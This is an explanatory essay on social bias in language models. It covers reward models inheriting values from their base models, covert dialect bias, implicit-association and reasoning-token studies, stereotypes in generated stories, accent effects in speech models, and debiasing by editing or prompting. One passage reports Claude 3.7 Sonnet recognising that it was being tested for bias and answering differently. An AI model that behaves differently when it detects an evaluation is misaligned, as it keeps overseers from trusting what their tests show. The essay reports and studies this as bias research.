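A model trained only to earn reward can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to this trade-off:

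tuned probability of an answer = base probability × exp(*β* × reward) ÷ *Z*

The number *β* sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and *Z* rescales the results so that the probabilities of all answers to a request add up to 1. The "base" is whatever model the developer starts with, which has normally had instruction tuning already. For two answers to the same request, *Z* cancels out:

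tuned odds = base odds × exp(*β* × difference in reward)

Suppose a model asked for a story about an engineer makes the engineer a man nine times as often as a woman. If both kinds of story get the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The odds become even if the scaled reward (*β* times the reward) is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, for stories where the engineer is a woman. The table shows the effect of other differences in scaled reward, both for engineers and for nurses, whom the same model makes women nine times out of ten.

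| Scaled reward advantage for women | Women among engineers | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6% | 85% |
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 23% | 96% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 69% | 99% |

In every row, the odds that a character is a woman are 81 times as high for nurses as for engineers. A reward that favours women equally in all occupations therefore raises their share in each one without weakening the link between gender and occupation. OLMo's stories changed in roughly this way during post-training. The last row also shows how easily a reward can overshoot, which is one way alignment could create new biases.

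Removing the link between gender and occupation would require an advantage of 2.2 for women in stories about engineers and for men in stories about nurses. Ordinary ratings are unlikely to provide this, because a rater who compares two stories about engineers has no reason to mark down the better one for having a male engineer, and never sees what share of the engineers are women across a thousand stories.

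The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. Under it, a large enough difference in reward can outweigh any odds set by the base model, so no bias has to be permanent. But when two answers get the same reward, the base model's bias toward one of them remains.

### Values that reward models inherit

The reward can also be biased. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model to score answers. Pretraining can therefore affect the finished chatbot through both the base probabilities and the reward.

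Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each reward model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

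The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring answers overall, both groups had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

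The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This helps rule out the possibility that a model ranks "success" highly just because it is a common answer to any question. A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both kinds of question, which is hard to interpret as approval of authority.

Models meant to represent people's preferences were found to differ according to the model they were built from. Neither family is biased in an absolute sense, because nobody has a standard for how much a reward model should favour love over freedom.

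#### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten reward models also differed in their preference data, so the researchers looked for the same split in the underlying language models. They found it in the word probabilities of both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

They then used the formula in reverse, to find the reward that would turn any language model into any other. Apart from a constant, the scaled reward for a word is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the second model to its probability in the first. If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 2% and Llama gave it 20% (invented figures), the scaled reward for turning Gemma into Llama would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

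This measure gives too much weight to meaningless tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama would get a reward of 6.9, although neither model is likely to write it. The researchers therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.25 for "Freedom" in this example and almost zero for the meaningless token.

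Of the 85,517 tokens that the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 model families share, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from the small Gemma to the small Llama. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from one to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

#### Training on identical preferences

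In the most informative experiment, researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. The researchers repeated this with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the data had little effect on the gap, but the amount mattered, and mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

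Two other comparisons suggest that figure is optimistic. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 preference pairs. Existing Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, which another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, also differed strikingly from each other. But that team's method is designed to preserve the model's ability to write text and may also preserve its values, so the comparison doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary preference pairs would fail to close the gap.

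Christian and colleagues trained only small models and used LoRA, which might help the starting model's leanings survive. They also didn't use the reward models to train any chatbots, and inferred the effect on chatbots from how the reward models ranked single words. Still, the experiment held the preferences constant and changed only the starting model, so the differences between the reward models must come from the starting model. A developer who collects preferences from a representative panel can still end up with a reward model that partly reflects pretraining text that someone else chose.

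### Open and covert bias

Researchers working on word embeddings were the first to argue about whether a safeguard removes an association or only hides it. One early remedy subtracted the direction in which "he" and "she" differ, so that "nurse" was no closer to one than to the other. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that "nurse" was still close to other words stereotyped as female, such as "receptionist", after this change. A classifier could use such neighbours to recover the old gender associations of most words.

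In a 2024 study of language models, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues distinguished overt stereotypes, which appear when a prompt names a group, from covert ones, which appear when only the dialect of a text suggests who wrote it. The models' overt stereotypes about African Americans were fairly positive, but their covert stereotypes about speakers of African American English were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. The models also more often suggested that these speakers should get less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes or be sentenced to death. Training on human feedback did not reduce the covert prejudice, and could widen the gap between overt and covert stereotypes.

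Later studies looked for hidden associations without using dialect. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes two of them. In one, from 2024, GPT-3.5 filled in sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" with women and men in the stereotyped places, then labelled its own sentences "wrong". In the other, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test by asking commercial models to place names such as Julia and Ben next to words such as "home" and "work". The models chose stereotyped pairings more often than the reverse, although their developers had trained them to avoid expressing bias.

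#### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai object that such pairings show only what a model produces, whereas the test measures speed in people. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026, they therefore used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and counted the tokens in those steps. One prompt, for example, tells the model always to sort men under "career" and women under "family", then asks it to sort "Steve". Another prompt reverses the rule. Lee and Lai treat extra tokens under the reversed rule as similar to a person's slower response.

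OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens for the unexpected pairing in nine of ten tests, and about 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight, with smaller differences. Since the ten tests include flowers and insects as well as race and gender, the extra tokens are best understood as a response to any unfamiliar pairing, including those that go against a stereotype.

Unlike other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype in all six tests about race and gender. A topic analysis found that it discussed the task's relevance to bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for other models, and it often identified the Implicit Association Test by name. But for young and old people, it used more tokens when the rule went against the stereotype, as other models did. This suggests that its safety training changed its behavior on the subjects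 developers worry about most, but not on age. Because the model often recognized the test, the reversed results are a poor guide to how it behaves when nothing in the prompt looks like a test of bias.

The models also differed in when they refused, with 85% of o3-mini's refusals coming when the rule went against the stereotype and 84% of Claude's coming when the rule fitted it. A safeguard that mostly blocks sentences that go against a stereotype, such as "Steve belongs with family", could reinforce that stereotype, even if its developers meant to weaken it.

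The token counts need some caution because extra tokens may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely affected its performance. Lee and Lai also found that the content of the reasoning did not readily explain the differences in length.

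### Stereotypes in open-ended stories

Developers report their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. According to *StereoTales*, the early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of 99.7% on BBQ, the question-answering test. But BBQ tests whether a model avoids a stereotype that the question presents, and most users never ask such questions.

The *StereoTales* researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. For a fixed fact *a* and an attribute *b*, the researchers calculated

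lift = share of *b* among characters with *a* ÷ share of *b* among all characters

If 5% of all characters worked in finance and 15% of Jewish characters did, the association would have a lift of 3. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and asked 247 people in Britain whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. They counted an association as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 out of 5.

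All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones. All 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests common causes such as similar pretraining text. Larger models did no better. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so a developer who tests only in English will miss many of them.

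Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells testing of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding problems that standard benchmarks miss. They have published their data and code, which lets others check the counts. The counts are easy to misread because they show how many different associations a model has, and an association with a high lift can still be rare. With only 36 stories per fixed attribute in each language, weaker associations would often go undetected. Because the researchers tested only finished models, they can't tell how many more harmful associations there would have been without safeguards.

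The models also rated how harmful the associations were, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. They rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, education, income and immigration status as less harmful. The differences are small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but they are consistent with Claude's results on the association tests. Safeguards seem to work best for the groups that fairness research has studied longest. The raters were 90% white and all lived in Britain, so comparison with another panel might have shown the models underrating harm to different groups.

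### Dialects

Dialect is a useful test of covert bias because researchers can change it without mentioning a group. The usual method comes from the matched guise technique of the 1960s, in which people hear the same speaker say the same thing in two dialects and rate the speaker's character.

Comparing standard American English with African American English doesn't show whether a model reacts to race or to the dialect's lower prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. According to Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. They had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how strongly the models associated each writer with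 words such as "reliable" and "shady". From over half a million judgements, they found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

Orji argues that because the dialect and standard sentences have the same meaning, any difference in how a model rates their writers must come from the dialect. This argument is convincing but incomplete, because dialect sentences also tend to contain spellings and constructions that are rare in training text. A model could rate their writers lower partly because the text is unfamiliar, although the harm to a rejected tenant would be the same. Testing the model on standard sentences with unusual spellings that aren't linked to any group would help to show whether unfamiliarity contributes.

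The way a system is used also affects how much bias it shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets that said the same thing in standard and African American English, first separately and then together. The models showed more bias when they compared the writers directly. An audit that scores one job application at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a program that ranks applicants against one another.

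Covert bias is not always stronger than overt bias. AlphaGalileo's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* describes a study of ten models and seven dialects in which bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. One plausible reason is that developers have trained models to be careful about African Americans but not about speakers of Bavarian. If so, the gap that Hofmann and colleagues found between covert and overt bias comes from safeguards aimed at particular groups and won't appear where those safeguards are missing.

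Preference training could add to the problem if reward models prefer standard English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues compared reward models' preferences on paired texts and reported biases against African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that dialect biases persist throughout model development. One of its tests compares the reward for the same answer when the question is in standard English and in African American English.

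A reward model does harm if dialect bias changes how it ranks answers to the same question, for example by scoring a reply in standard English above an equally good one in the user's dialect. Under the preference-training formula, lowering the score of every answer to a question in dialect by the same amount would not change the tuned model, because the difference cancels out in *Z*. Studies of dialect bias in reward models are therefore most informative when they compare answers to the same question.

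### Accents

A speaker's voice, as well as their words, can affect the answers of models that take speech as input. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared three such models' answers to speakers with six English accents. The answers were equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, but the advice differed in how helpful it was. The gap in helpfulness between southern British and eastern European accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio, while the largest gap between any two accents for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points.

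These differences deserve to be taken seriously mainly because a test for rude or condescending replies would have missed them. The study found such effects small and, in one statistical analysis, indistinguishable from one another. For example, when a language model picked the worst answer in each of 238 groups, it chose the one given to the eastern European speaker 52 times, when chance would give about 40.

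The amount of bias measured also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent. In a check with recordings of 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate. The models ranked similarly from most to least biased on a second collection of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76, so the differences between them are probably not due to a few unusual voices.

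In multiple-choice tests, accent can matter less than the order of the options. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) gives results for two versions of Voxtral, a speech model. The more accurate version scored 78.75% to 80.5% on English questions with American, British and Indian speakers. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points. These results are compatible with those of *VIBE*, because multiple-choice questions have a correct answer, while advice can vary in many ways without being wrong.

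### Editing the model and changing the prompt

Model editing is meant to change one association without retraining the whole model. A typical method starts with pairs such as "The nurse said that she" and "The nurse said that he". It searches for a small change to the parameters that makes the two equally likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text.

An edit that reduces gender bias for "nurse" may be too narrow to affect "midwife", or a story where only a name indicates the nurse's gender. It may also fail in other languages, since switching off a feature inside a model seldom had similar effects across languages.

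An edit can also change more than intended, because the same parameters and activations serve many purposes. For example, strong steering made models less toxic but worse at predicting ordinary text. SentDebias, by contrast, made almost no difference after fine-tuning on biographies.

Fine-tuning can be very effective at changing the answers it targets. To check their measure of values, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favor authority. They used 360 pairs, each matching a question about the best thing in the world with one of ten answers, such as "obedience" or "duty". The model then answered nine new versions of the question with words from those ten answers. Of the ten word lists in the moral dictionary, only the targeted list had a different score after the fine-tuning.

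Training on 360 examples was enough to replace a model's answers, while 77,000 preference pairs did not remove a gap between two reward models. This is probably because every example was about the question being tested, and most preference pairs are about something else. A developer could use the same method to train a model to give balanced answers, but would need to know in advance which questions will reveal a bias. The test didn't check whether the model valued authority in longer answers or on other subjects.

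Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. *StereoTales* compared a neutral prompt with one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and another that forbade stereotypical depictions. Forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, but encouraging diversity produced about as many as the neutral prompt.

Telling models to value diversity almost eliminated segregation in the hiring game because a model could follow that instruction only by spreading groups across jobs. A model writing a set of stories can include many kinds of people and still give each the stereotypical job. The instruction that forbade stereotypes is closer to what the researchers measured, but it also reduced the total number of associations, so it may make stories less varied or less realistic in ways the count does not measure.

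### The case for safeguards and the limits of the tests

Someone who applies for a flat is affected by the decision and the reply, not by the associations that remain in the model's parameters. A safeguard works if it reliably stops a stereotype from affecting either, even if a researcher can still detect the stereotype with a classifier. Covert bias weakens this argument only where it affects an output that matters.

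Some evidence suggests that safeguards can reduce implicit associations too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on association tasks with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, but the effect varied between models and types of bias. It also differed between social and non-social associations, which suggests that reasoning has an effect specific to stereotypes. In people, deliberate thought brings answers closer to the attitudes they consciously hold. The study proposes that something similar may happen in models, but reasoning might also just help a model recognise that it is being tested for bias, as Claude did.

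The association tests may be poor predictors of harm. They ask a model to pair names such as Julia and Ben with words such as "home" and "work", which users almost never do. Because the model must choose even when it has little basis for choosing, the test can reveal a preference that never matters elsewhere. The best evidence against this concern is Bai and colleagues' 2025 study, which found that models' results on the association test correlated with biased decisions in other tasks. However, those decisions were also part of an experiment, so the correlation is between artificial tasks.

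The accent results suggest that a test might predict which models are more biased without predicting which tasks will show more bias. In *VIBE*, the ranking of models was consistent across two sets of recordings, but the average bias was about four times as large for giving advice as for reviewing job candidates. A company that offers health or legal advice would therefore have underestimated its model's bias if it had relied on the test with job candidates.

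Low bias scores, like high ones, may not carry over to other tasks. A model with a near-perfect score on BBQ may still write stereotyped stories, and one that replies politely may still give some groups worse advice. The most direct check is to send the same application under different names and count the interviews, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. A developer can do this with the real prompt, documents and decision rule, changing only the name, dialect or accent. This would also show whether a safeguard that works on a benchmark still works in the finished product.
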